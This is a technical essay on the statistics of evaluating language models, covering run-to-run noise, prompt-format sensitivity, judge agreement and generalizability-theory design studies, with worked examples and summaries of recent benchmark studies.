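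Two effects produced this gain. Between the strict setting and three times the recommended resources, the share of attempts that crashed for infrastructure reasons fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the score didn't change detectably, because most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway. Above that level, crashes fell by another 1.6 points while the score rose by almost 4 points. The agent could now use approaches that had been impossible, such as installing large software packages. On one statistical task, some models start by installing standard data-science tools, which use up the memory under a tight limit, while others write the mathematics themselves and need very little. A memory limit can therefore change the gap between two models as well as their scores.

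This is systematic error, and averaging fifty runs on the same undersized machine won't remove it. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the baseline memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps below 3 points until the setups are known to match. It also noticed, but did not measure, that pass rates varied with the time of day, probably because of server traffic. Repeating a test at different times and on different days turns that effect into chance error.

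Time limits can also affect scores. Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, gave agents 5, 10 or 20 minutes for scientific tasks, and also varied the model, the information in the prompt and other settings. Extra time helped only agents that had enough information or a capable enough model to use it. Even with these changes, about 54% of the variance in scores came from differences between repeated runs of the same configuration.

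Terminal-Bench 4.0 uses Anthropic's method to choose its limits. Its maintainers ran the tasks with ample resources, then chose settings that don't affect the final scores, including an eight-hour time limit per task. Leading models now rarely reach that limit, although Sonnet 5 sometimes did. Infrastructure problems can also change which tasks count. OpenAI tested o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks for this reason, according to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*. A model that solved 70% of those 477 could have scored between 67% and 71% on the full set.

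### The intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation (ICC), introduced as $\rho$ for groups of related questions, also works for repeated runs of one item. It then expresses the split between questions and runs as one number:

$$ICC = \frac{\sigma_Q^2}{\sigma_Q^2 + \sigma_R^2}$$

For a single model, it is the share of the variance in individual results that comes from differences between items. For A it is 0.11/0.16, or 0.69.

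Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, ran agents 64 times per question on GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. On its 26 hardest questions, GPT-4o with web search succeeded 6.6% of the time and had an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.30, so 70% of the variance came from differences between repeated attempts at the same question. GPT-5 succeeded 44.2% of the time, with an ICC of 0.63.

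A gain in accuracy can be trustworthy even if the ICC doesn't rise, although Mustahsan and colleagues argue otherwise. An agent with a 95% chance of answering each question correctly would have an ICC of 0, because the questions wouldn't differ in difficulty for it, yet it would be far more dependable than GPT-4o was here. On FRAMES, a test of finding and combining information, GPT-5 scored 77% with an ICC of 0.50, while GPT-4o scored 64% with an ICC of 0.74. Whether GPT-5's lead is real depends on the standard error of the gap. The ICC measures differences between questions for one agent, so a low value doesn't mean that the benchmark ranks agents badly.

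The ICC is more useful for avoiding the common mistake of treating five runs of 500 items as 2,500 independent results, which would give A's score a standard error of 0.8 points instead of 1.5. The design effect corrects this by treating each item's runs as a group. In Zhou and colleagues' data, the median ICC was 0.74. The pooled intervals were about half as wide as they should have been for a claim about new problems, but about twice as wide as necessary for a claim about the same 99 problems.

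Estimating an ICC takes fewer runs than Mustahsan and colleagues suggest. They recommend 8 to 16 runs per question, and at least 32 for the hardest ones, because their estimates kept falling as they added runs. For GPT-4o on GAIA's easiest questions, the estimate fell from 0.65 with two runs to 0.56 with 64. But their formula doesn't correct for a small number of runs. Without that correction, two runs would give an estimate of about 0.64 even if the true ICC were 0.56. Zhou and colleagues, who made the correction, found two or three runs sufficient.

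### Which items really changed

Repeated runs also make it possible to ask whether a new version of a model does better or worse on a particular item. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, borrowed a method for this from clinical psychology, where the reliable change index shows whether a patient's score has moved by more than measurement error. For an item, the index is

$$RCI = \frac{p_{\text{new}} - p_{\text{old}}}{\sqrt{SEM_{\text{new}}^2 + SEM_{\text{old}}^2}}$$

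where each $p$ is the share of runs passed and each $SEM$ is the standard error of measurement for one version of the model. A value beyond ±1.96 counts as a reliable change.

Cacioli gave 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions ten times each to two versions of two small models. The score rose by only 2.8 points from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3, but 306 questions reliably improved and 254 reliably got worse. For half of these questions, the number of correct runs changed by at least nine out of ten, which chance can't explain. From Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 the score rose by 1.6 points, and again only slightly more questions improved than got worse. Llama 3.1 scored lower than its predecessor in physics, and Qwen 3 scored lower than its predecessor in law, although both improved overall.

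The exact counts of reliable changes are less certain. Cacioli used one error size for every item in a pair of versions, and under that rule a change of two passes in ten counts as reliable. If an item has a 50% chance of passing in both versions, two sets of ten runs will differ by at least that much about half the time. Cacioli reports that using separate error sizes for different levels of difficulty flagged even more changes overall, but those error sizes would be larger for items of middling difficulty. The paper also gives two different totals for the reliable changes in the Llama pair, 426 and 591.

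Single runs were a poor guide to these changes. Cacioli compared the Llama results with one answer per question from each version at temperature 0. The single answers missed 179 (42%) of the 425 reliable changes, although some of those 425 were probably false alarms. They also differed on 329 questions, 83 (25%) of which had not reliably changed.

### Training seeds and checkpoints

Training also involves random choices, such as the order of the data, and a seed fixes them. Running the finished model again doesn't show how it would have turned out with a different seed. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka cite a 2020 study in which Dodge and colleagues fine-tuned one model 2,100 times, changing only the seed, and found substantial differences in the results.

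Variation between training seeds matters for claims about a training method. Suppose A and B come from two methods, and retraining with a new seed would typically move each model's true score by 1 point. With five runs per item, the standard error of the gap between the methods is then 1.8 points instead of 1.1. Reducing this added error requires training more copies with each method, because more runs of the same two models don't affect it. Someone choosing between A and B as finished products can ignore seed variation.

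Training more copies is expensive, so developers often compare models at several saved checkpoints instead. Every checkpoint answers the same items, as Wang points out, so a plot of scores over time shows run noise but not question noise. Even if B is ahead of A at every checkpoint, its lead may depend on which questions were chosen. Wang examined two training runs that started from the same model and were tested on SWE-bench Verified. The question part of the standard error was about a sixth of the run part, so the plot was a fair guide to which model was better. With one answer per task, the gap was 1.7 standard errors, and averaging over five consecutive checkpoints raised it to 3.5. This is strong evidence that one of the two runs produced the better model. It is much weaker evidence that the same method would win again, because neighbouring checkpoints share a training seed.

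## Changing the prompt format

Repeated runs show how much a score varies when nothing about the test changes. But the score can also depend on the wording of the instructions, the labels on the answer options and the layout of the answer, which another careful evaluator might have chosen differently. Prompt noise is the variation in scores caused by changing these choices while keeping the meaning the same. Repeating a test with one prompt doesn't reveal this noise, because the prompt has the same effect on every run.

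### Equivalent prompts as parallel forms

Exam boards sometimes write two versions of an exam, called parallel forms, that should be interchangeable. The correlation between candidates' scores on the two forms is another estimate of reliability. Two prompt formats for one benchmark can be used in the same way, except that the questions stay the same and only their presentation changes.

It is difficult to decide which formats are interchangeable. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) requires variants to keep the same task, benchmark content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring method. Li and Ni use a simpler rule based on whether a published result would name the setting. Nobody reports a score "with the options in reverse order", so option order is something to average over. People do report "two-shot accuracy", meaning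 accuracy with two solved examples in the prompt, so Li and Ni treat zero-shot and two-shot prompts as different tests. They decide this before seeing the data and treat doubtful cases as different tests, because averaging two settings that rank models differently can hide the reversal, whereas separating two that agree only reduces statistical power. In their own data, 16 of 270 pairs of models changed order between zero-shot and two-shot prompts.

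After choosing what to vary, the evaluator writes the variants or generates them with a language model, and checks that each one keeps the meaning and the correct answer. Every model then answers the same items in every format. The evaluator measures how much the scores and the ranking of the models change across formats, since one can change much more than the other.

### Shifts that cancel and shifts that don't

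Write model $m$'s score in format $f$ as

$$X_{mf} = T_m + c_f + d_{mf} + e_{mf}$$

$T_m$ is the model's average over all suitable formats, $c_f$ is the effect of the format on every model, $d_{mf}$ is its additional effect on this model, and $e_{mf}$ is run noise. Like any error common to both models, $c_f$ drops out of the gap between A and B, but $d_{mf}$ doesn't. Suppose A and B answer the 500 items in four formats:

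| Format | A | B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 78% | +2 |
| 2 | 74% | 73% | +1 |
| 3 | 82% | 78% | +4 |
| 4 | 76% | 77% | −1 |

A's score has a standard deviation of 3.7 points across the formats, but the gap between the models has a standard deviation of only 2.1 points, because much of the change is common to both. Some of the variation in the gap is run noise, which alone gives it a standard deviation of 1.4 points on the same items. Subtracting the run-noise variance from the gap's total variance (4.3 − 2.0) leaves 2.3, so the formats themselves contribute a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. This estimate is rough because it comes from only four formats.

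An evaluator who runs each item five times in one format would calculate a standard error of 1.1 points for the gap between the two models. Accounting for the choice of format raises it to 1.9. Using a different format for each of the five runs would lower it to 1.3 with almost no extra work, provided both models get the same formats.

Searching for the best format is a poor substitute for averaging across formats. In *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, Du, Liang and colleagues (2026) compared 20 prompts on five random samples of 200 questions. The prompt that ranked first most often did so in only 20% to 60% of the samples, depending on the model and benchmark.

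Prompt format affects individual items more than total scores. Li and Ni measured how difficult each item was for a given model. Results from a single combination of wording and option order had a reliability of at most 0.65. By the Spearman–Brown formula, averaging over their 16 combinations would raise a reliability of 0.65 to 0.97.

### How far scores and rankings move

In 2023, Sclar and colleagues changed details such as separators, spacing and capital letters in prompts that contained solved examples, and found that LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy differed by up to 76 percentage points. Typical differences were smaller, and the model is now old.

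Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, tested newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They altered questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks in four ways: changing words with typos or extra spaces, padding the prompt with characters such as quotation marks, adding context such as a persona, and paraphrasing. The table gives the drop from the original score to the lowest score in each group, in percentage points, averaged over the benchmarks:

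| Model | Word changes | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

The word changes lowered every model's score by a similar amount, so their effects mostly cancel out when models are compared. Padding does change the comparison, because it lowered Llama's score by over 20 points more than GPT-5's. These figures are worst cases within each group, so a typical change lowers scores less. The typos were also severe, with each word having a 50% chance of getting one. A question with typos in half its words may still have the same correct answer, but it is hardly a parallel form of the clean question, because it tests how well a model handles bad typing.

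Romanou and colleagues found that a single alteration to the prompt changed the order of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases, though even one swap between neighbours counts as a change. For the mildest alterations, the average rank correlation with the original order was about 0.9, which is what two swaps between neighbours would give. Padding the prompt with quotation marks or new lines was more disruptive, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.67 when the prompt had no solved examples. They ran each condition once, so they can't separate the effect of the prompt from random variation between runs.

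They also report that prompt alterations account for about half of the performance variance in most of the open-weight models and over a quarter in the commercial ones. This divides the variance the way the previous section divided it into question noise and run noise, with prompts in place of runs. The shares apply to single answers, not to differences between models' scores. For a model that scores 80%, half the variance of a single answer is 0.08. If the changes were independent from item to item, they would give a 500-item score a standard deviation of only 1.3 points.

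Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) found much more stable rankings in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*. They had GPT-4o mini write five paraphrases of each of about 53,000 multiple-choice questions, then tested 34 models. Most models scored lower on the paraphrases. On MMLU, 28 did worse, five stayed about the same and one improved. But on every benchmark, Kendall's rank correlation between the original and paraphrased results was above 0.9, so fewer than about 28 of the 561 pairs of models changed order.

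Two features of the study favoured a stable ranking. The models ranged from one with 87% average accuracy down to six that scored at chance level, and almost any test would rank models that far apart in roughly the same order. The researchers also picked a paraphrase at random for each question, so the effects of easier and harder wordings largely cancelled out within each model's score, which wouldn't happen with a new instruction template.

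Scores may be lower on the paraphrases because models saw the original wording in training, in which case the original and the paraphrase aren't parallel forms for them. The drop was somewhat more common on older benchmarks, which fits this explanation, but the trend across six benchmarks was not statistically significant. Some paraphrases may also have lost part of the original meaning. Lunardi and colleagues checked for this only indirectly and call for manual checks.

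A model can look far less stable when judged by its individual answers than by its overall score. *The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models on 1,500 problems from three benchmarks, with about 20 rewordings of each problem. Phi-4 scored 93.4% on the original GSM8K problems. It solved 99.2% of them in at least one wording, but only 38.2% in every wording.

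Much of that range comes from counting only the best and worst results across wordings. A model with an independent 95% chance of success on each of 21 wordings would get all of them right on only 34% of problems. A model that scores 93.4% can gain at most 6.6 points from rewording, which weakens Thakur and colleagues' conclusion that the best models' scores depend most on wording. They base it on strong models losing far more answers to rewording than they gain. The strongest models on GSM8K also had the highest worst-case scores, and ranking by the worst case instead of the original score changed the order only of models whose original scores were within four points of each other.

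The kinds of rewording that did the most harm were largely the same across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.77 between pairs of models. Models lost 48.9% of their correct answers when a problem was broken into a series of smaller questions, and 11.7% when whitespace was added. The correlation suggests that much of the effect is common to all the models, although a similar ranking doesn't mean that the losses were equally large.

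Averaging over many prompts leaves little prompt noise. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, analysed 15 models' answers to MMLU questions in 100 prompt variants. The order of the models was clear when they treated the prompts as a sample and the subjects as fixed, but when they treated the 57 subjects as the sample, the ranks overlapped and any of three models could have been fourth. For a general claim based on MMLU scores averaged over 100 prompts, the choice of subjects is therefore a bigger concern than the choice of prompts.

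Even with few prompts, small changes in score can cause large changes in rank. On *MÖVE* (2026), a German public-sector benchmark, the typical model's overall score varied across three prompts by about 14% of the gap between the best and worst of 15 models. Some models still shifted by as many as seven places, mostly in the middle of the table, where a change of 0.01 or 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1 was enough to pass several others.

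### Is it the model or the marking?

Changing the prompt format can lower a score because the model gets more answers wrong, or because the marking software fails to recognize correct ones. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of the reported sensitivity to prompt format comes from marking errors.

Researchers tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates that varied the instructions and the option labels. For multiple-choice questions, they first used log-likelihood scoring, which compares the probabilities a model gives to the options without having it write an answer. They then had the models write answers and used a judge to compare these with the answer key. On the science questions of ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates under log-likelihood scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the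 judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points.

The order of the models became more stable too. The middle columns give the average rank correlation between templates for the same four open-weight models. The last column gives the share of 50 questions on which human markers found Gemma-2's answers either all right or all wrong across the 12 templates:

| Benchmark | Log-likelihood | Judge | Same result in all 12 |
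|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenBookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |

These results are strong evidence against using log-likelihood scoring to compare models across templates, but they don't show that the models are insensitive to the prompt. On the difficult questions of GPQA, nearly half of Gemma-2's answers switched between right and wrong when the template changed, even when people marked them. Switching to a judge also changed the task, since the models could now write out an answer. A judge isn't always necessary, because on the mathematics benchmark MATH, a program that recognizes equivalent expressions gave the same correlation as the judge, 0.96.

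Changing the prompt format can greatly change a model's score if the scoring software can't read some of the answers. *Format Sensitivity Index* (Mehta, 2026) tested four models with five answer formats on seven benchmarks. The average difference between the best and worst format was 76 points for Phi-4 and 2.4 for Qwen-2.5-72B. When the prompt asked for JSON, a standard data format, Phi-4 usually wrapped its answer in extra formatting marks, so the software could read only 2.8% of its answers and the score was 0.7%. A limit of 24 tokens per answer probably lowered scores further, especially in the format that asked for reasoning before the final answer.

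*The Calibration Floor* (2026) found a similar pattern in tests of whether models improve their answers when asked to revise them. It separated changes in whether an answer was readable from changes in its content. In 12 cases where at least 5% of first answers were unreadable, changes in readability usually had the larger effect, by a median of 5.5 points.

Marking failures can distort a comparison between models because their rates differ so much from model to model. In *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), a rule-based parser, which extracts the answer from a model's text, failed on 47.4% of the MMLU-Pro answers from a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and 3.3% of those from a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model.

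Whether an unreadable answer is a marking error depends on what the score is for. A company whose software accepts only plain JSON would be right to count Phi-4's answers as failures, but someone measuring how much science Phi-4 knows would be wrong to do so.

The main objection to using a judge is that its verdicts may depend on the wording of its instructions. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) replies to Hua and colleagues on this point and measures that effect separately. Thakur and colleagues used a lenient judge that accepted "12", "twelve" and "a dozen" as the same answer, and still found many changes between right and wrong when they reworded the questions. This is compatible with the findings of Hua and colleagues, who changed the instructions around a question, not the question itself. Rigid marking probably explains most of the largest swings from changes of template,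 but not all of the effect of rewording a problem.

### Checking the prompt test itself

A bug in a prompt test's software can also make its result wrong. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) found several such bugs in their own test of two 7-billion-parameter models on five safety benchmarks. These bugs and the weaknesses of the studies above suggest what an evaluator should check.

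**The altered prompt has to reach the model.** One format change altered the labels on the answer options, but the code that built the prompts for scoring ignored it. As a result, every "altered" prompt on two benchmarks, TruthfulQA and BBQ, was identical to the original, and the models would have appeared perfectly stable. An earlier check had found almost no identical prompts, but it examined different code. A check for identical prompts must compare the exact text that the model receives.

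**The variants must all mean the same thing.** An earlier version of JudgeSense, since withdrawn, included an instruction that reversed the meaning of the answers, which made every judge look inconsistent. Language models can check many variants for changes in meaning, but people should check a sample. Romanou and colleagues did both for their riskiest alterations. Their language model judge found that essential information was lost in five of 2,400 cases, and it agreed with the human experts 94% of the time. Thakur and colleagues relied on language models alone, although some of their rewordings removed content or added ambiguity. When they changed which models generated, checked and marked the rewordings, the average share of problems lost to rewording fell from 46% to as low as 34%.

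**The marking software has to read nearly every answer.** In one of Li, Fan and Zhuang's tests, the parser could extract an answer from only 44% of Qwen-2.5-7B's responses to TruthfulQA, and the software counted the rest as wrong. Any format that changed how often the parser worked would therefore have changed the score. They now require at least 95% of answers to be readable. That is still too lenient for comparing A and B, since 5% of 500 items is 25 and the models are only ten items apart. The unreadable share should be reported for each model and format, and it should be well below the gap in question. (Their repair was to score by log-likelihood, which makes every answer readable but is the method that Hua and colleagues found so sensitive to the template.)

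**The evaluator should also rerun the original prompt as a control.** Otherwise, ordinary variation between runs will look like sensitivity to format. Bellibatlu and colleagues give each judge both wordings twice, then subtract its disagreement between runs of the same wording from its disagreement between wordings.

**Consistency is only informative if the model does better than chance.** A model that always picks the first option gives the same answer however a question is paraphrased. Among the smaller models in Lunardi and colleagues' study, the less accurate ones tended to be more consistent. Qwen-2.5-7B scored 34% on BBQ, a three-option test of social bias, and its answers didn't change when the researchers swapped the groups mentioned in the questions. The model could be unbiased, but with a score so close to chance, it could equally be ignoring the question.

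If reversing the meaning of a question doesn't change any answers on a test where it should, something is probably broken. It is also suspicious if changes of format and wording have exactly zero effect. This happened on ToxiGen, a test of recognizing hateful statements, when Li, Fan and Zhuang introduced a new fault while repairing the one with the option labels. Their software looked for two possible answers among the model's 50 most likely next tokens, usually found neither, and then chose the same default each time. The scores looked plausible, and the researchers discovered the fault only by inspecting the probabilities behind them.

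## Graders, and dividing the noise among its sources

A program can mark multiple-choice answers, but essays, summaries and conversations need a grader, usually a language model called a judge. The judge adds its own errors. It can score the same answer differently when someone reruns it or rewords its instructions, and it can score some answers higher for reasons unrelated to quality.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had two judges score the answers to 29 questions 50 times each. The intraclass correlation of a single score was 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini, so measurement error made up about 42% and 23% of the variance, respectively. Those shares would have been smaller if the answers had varied more in quality.

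Rerunning a judge on the same answers doesn't reveal a bias that is the same each time. *Ask Which, Not How Good* had four judges compare models' answers with those of a fixed baseline model, showing each pair of answers in both orders. A model won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. This advantage doesn't cancel out when models are compared, because it varied between models with a standard deviation of 7.3 points, though some of that variation is chance because each model had only 24 items. Showing every pair in both orders and averaging the results removes the bias.

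Other biases are harder to remove. A judge may prefer its own answers, but it may also misjudge any answer to a question it can't solve, and those errors can look like favouritism. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore defines self-preference as how much more likely a judge is to favour its own inferior answer than an equally poor one from another model.

### Agreement beyond chance

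Two judges that pass most answers will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of answers on which the judges agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned verdicts at random in its usual proportions. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level expected by chance.

Suppose two judges each pass 80% of answers and agree on 90%. By chance they would agree on $0.8^2 + 0.2^2$, or 68%, so kappa is 0.69. Now suppose they are checking for unsafe responses and each calls 94% safe, and they again agree on 90%. Chance agreement is now 88.7%, and kappa is only 0.11. The low figure is appropriate because each judge flags 6% of the responses, but both flag the same response in only 1% of cases. Kappa depends on the mix of answers as well as on the judges, so values from different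 datasets aren't directly comparable.

On a ten-point scale, ordinary kappa treats a 7 and an 8 as a complete disagreement, the same as a 1 and a 10. Weighted kappa counts larger differences more heavily. Fleiss' kappa extends the unweighted version to more than two graders. Krippendorff's alpha, which is unrelated to Cronbach's, can weight differences by size, handle more than two graders, and allow for missing grades.

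### Rewording the judge's instructions

In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) took published judge prompts and had Claude 3 Opus write four paraphrases of each. For example, one version asked whether a response was understandable, and another asked whether it was clear and easy to comprehend. Five models then graded the same answers with all five versions of each prompt.

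When the judges used the same prompt five times at a temperature close to 0, Fleiss' kappa was 0.89. With the different wordings, the judges averaged 0.40, while ten people reached 0.80. The paper's headline figure for the judges is 0.24, possibly because it includes disagreement between the five models. Agreement was highest on whether an answer followed from the evidence supplied, at 0.69, and much lower on ten-point ratings of open-ended answers, at 0.28.

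These figures probably overstate the problem for ratings on a scale, because Fleiss' kappa counts near misses as full disagreement. Krippendorff's alpha can count them as partial agreement, but it matched Fleiss' kappa on these tasks, which suggests that the researchers used its unweighted form. The paraphrases also weren't perfectly equivalent, as human raters gave them an average of 76 out of 100 for requiring the same task. Neither objection explains the low agreement on yes-or-no questions about dialogue, where kappa was 0.26 to 0.39 and people had little trouble with the same rewordings.

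Low agreement on single answers doesn't always change the order of the models. Subasic and colleagues ranked four models under each of the five wordings, using 100 answers per task. On one set of everyday conversations, the order never changed. On factual questions from SQuAD v2, Kendall's rank correlation between wordings averaged only 0.18, and GPT-4o ranged from first to third, even though the judges had been more consistent about the correctness of factual answers than about open-ended ones. The most likely explanation is that the four models were so close on SQuAD that a few changed verdicts were enough to reorder them.

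No prompt wording was reliably the best. On three datasets with human grades, scores from the best single prompt correlated with those grades at 0.44 to 0.49, while scores averaged over all five prompts correlated at 0.54 to 0.55. Subasic and colleagues didn't compare this with averaging five runs of one prompt, so part of the gain may come from repetition.

### From changed verdicts to changed rankings

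In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) measured how much a judge's inconsistency affects a whole leaderboard. Ten models each answered the Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2 items once. A judge at temperature 0 then compared each answer with a fixed reference answer ten times, so any change between runs came from the judge.

Two runs of the main judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave different verdicts on about 5% of comparisons. On Arena-Hard, the verdict changed at least once for only 12.5% of comparisons, and on those, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time. These changes largely cancelled out over hundreds of items, and the same models made up the top three and the top five in all ten runs.

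The order within the leaderboard was much less certain. Ayyagari resampled the items, drew one judge run for each, and counted a pair of neighbouring models as separated if the higher one stayed ahead in at least 95% of the samples. Six of the nine neighbouring pairs on Arena-Hard and four of nine on AlpacaEval 2 failed this test. The table shows how many pairs each source of noise left unresolved:

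| Benchmark | Question noise only | Judge noise only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard | 6 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 4 of 9 | 2 of 9 | 4 of 9 |

A perfectly consistent judge would therefore have left just as many pairs unresolved. With each of the other three judges, between two and seven of the nine pairs were unresolved, and judge noise added at most one pair to those that question noise alone left unresolved.

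Replacing the judge had a larger effect. On Arena-Hard, Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 disagreed on the order of about 8 of the 45 pairs of models, and Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 disagreed on about 13. On AlpacaEval 2, Gemini and Sonnet 4.5 disagreed on about one pair. A length limit had cut off roughly 13% of the Arena-Hard answers, and some of the disagreement there may come from judges treating unfinished answers differently. Gemini was the only judge to rank Gemini 2.5 Pro above Qwen3-235B, which looks like self-preference but could have the same cause.

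Claude Haiku 4.5 changed only 0.13% of its Arena-Hard verdicts, but this may be partly due to caching. Some services save a response and return the copy when they receive an identical request. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, caching initially affected 99.8% of the repeated gradings, which made the judges look perfectly consistent. Ayyagari didn't disable caching, so the measured rates of change are lower bounds.

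### Estimating every source from one design

Ayyagari separated two sources of noise. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book, separates as many as the data allow. It works best with a crossed design, in which every model answers every item under every prompt, preferably several times, and every judge grades every answer. The analysis then divides the variance of a single graded result into variance components:

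| Component | What it measures | Can it change the ranking? | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Stable differences between models | This is the signal | – |
| Item | Some items are harder for every model | No | More items |
| Prompt | Some prompts raise every model's score | No | More prompts |
| Judge | Some judges are more lenient to every model | No | More judges |
| Model-by-item | Some items suit particular models | Yes | More items |
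| Model-by-prompt | Some prompts suit particular models | Yes | More prompts |
| Model-by-judge | Some judges favour particular models | Yes | More judges |
| Run | The same model's results vary by chance | Yes | More answers of any kind |

Combinations of sources, including three-way combinations, also have components. The item-by-judge component, for example, measures how much judges differ over which items they mark strictly.

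In the split-half example, the five models' average scores on the four items were 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0, which have a variance of 0.156. Subtracting each model's and each item's average effect from the individual results leaves a variance of 0.125. Each model's score is an average over four items, so a quarter of that leftover variance, or 0.031, is error in the models' averages. Subtracting it from 0.156 gives a model component of 0.125. The same steps applied to the items' averages give an item component of 0.042.

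### Ranking models and reporting scores

These components lead to two reliability coefficients. One is for ranking models and the other is for their absolute scores:

$$E\rho^2 = \frac{\sigma^2_M}{\sigma^2_M + \sigma^2_\delta} \qquad\qquad \Phi = \frac{\sigma^2_M}{\sigma^2_M + \sigma^2_\Delta}$$

$\sigma^2_M$ is the model component. The relative error $\sigma^2_\delta$ adds up only the other components that involve the model, just as *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) adds up those that involve the patient. Each is divided by the number of items, prompts, judges or runs that the score averages over. The absolute error $\sigma^2_\Delta$ also includes the components that affect all models equally.

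In the small example, the coefficient for ranking is 0.125/0.156, or 0.80. It equals the KR-20 found earlier, because KR-20 is the ranking coefficient for a design with only models and items. The coefficient for absolute scores also counts the item component as error, so it is lower, at 0.75.

Anyone comparing a model with a fixed pass mark needs the absolute coefficient. The distinction between absolute scores and rankings also matters when reading published breakdowns of error variance. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* analysed three judges' verdicts on 141 responses to the safety benchmark AILuminate. Differences in the judges' overall strictness accounted for 43.8% of the error variance in the average safety score, and the wording of the judge's prompt accounted for under 0.5%. This is a good reason to distrust an absolute safety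 score from one judge, but it doesn't show that the models' order is unreliable. The reliability of the order depends on the model-by-judge component, which the analysis didn't estimate.

### How to spend five times the budget

Once the components are known, an evaluator can calculate the reliability of a design without running it. This is called a design study. Take these components for single pass-or-fail results:

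- Models: 0.0016, a standard deviation of 4 percentage points between models
- Model-by-item: 0.02
- Model-by-prompt: 0.0002, a standard deviation of 1.4 points
- Runs: 0.05

The error for ranking models with $n_i$ items, $n_p$ prompts and $n_r$ runs of each item under each prompt is

$$\sigma^2_\delta = \frac{0.02}{n_i} + \frac{0.0002}{n_p} + \frac{0.05}{n_i\,n_p\,n_r}$$

With 500 items, one prompt and one run, this comes to 0.00034, and reliability is 0.0016/0.00194, or 0.82. The table compares three ways of collecting five times as many answers. Variances are in squared percentage points, in which the model component is 16:

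| Design | Model-by-item | Model-by-prompt | Runs | Total error | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 items, one prompt, one run | 0.40 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 3.40 | 0.82 |
| Five runs | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.20 | 2.60 | 0.86 |
| 2,500 items | 0.08 | 2.00 | 0.20 | 2.28 | 0.88 |
| Five prompts | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

The model-by-prompt component contributes 2.00 of the total error of 3.40, although it is only 0.0002 and the other components are 0.02 and 0.05. A score averages those larger components over 500 items, while one prompt affects all 500 in the same way. More runs or items don't reduce the prompt's part, so reliability with one prompt cannot exceed 16/18, or 0.89. Using five prompts reduces the prompt's part to 0.40. It also produces five answers per item, which reduces run noise as much as five runs of one prompt would.

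The evaluator can get most of this improvement without extra runs by dividing the original 500 items among the five prompts, 100 to each, and using the same split for every model. The total error is then 0.40 + 0.40 + 1.00 = 1.80, and reliability is 0.90, which is higher than the evaluator would get by running one prompt five times or writing 2,000 new items.

For absolute scores, the advantage of more prompts is even larger. Suppose the item component is 0.09 and the prompt component is 0.001, so that changing the prompt typically moves every model's score by about 3 points. The absolute coefficient for the original design is then 0.51. It rises to 0.53 with five runs, 0.56 with 2,500 items, or 0.77 with five prompts.

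This order could easily reverse on a different benchmark, so the evaluator needs a small pilot study to estimate the components. On MMLU, *Hidden Measurement Error* found that about 80% of the error variance in the average score came from differences between items and only 2.7% from the prompt. That result depended on which prompts counted as equivalent. The study had excluded a fifth prompt, which didn't ask for the answer as a letter, because many of the resulting responses were cut off. Including it and marking those responses wrong would have raised the prompt's share to 70%.

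Closely related prompts also provide less information than the same number of independent prompts. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) used 36 prompts, made by pairing each of six versions of one part with each of six versions of another. Treating the prompts as independent gave a reliability of 0.63, and accounting for their shared parts reduced it to 0.26.

### The limit set by a single judge

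A judge acts like a prompt in this calculation because it grades every item. If one judge favours a model's style, more items won't help. As the number of items grows, reliability approaches

$$\frac{\sigma^2_M}{\sigma^2_M + \sigma^2_{MJ}}$$

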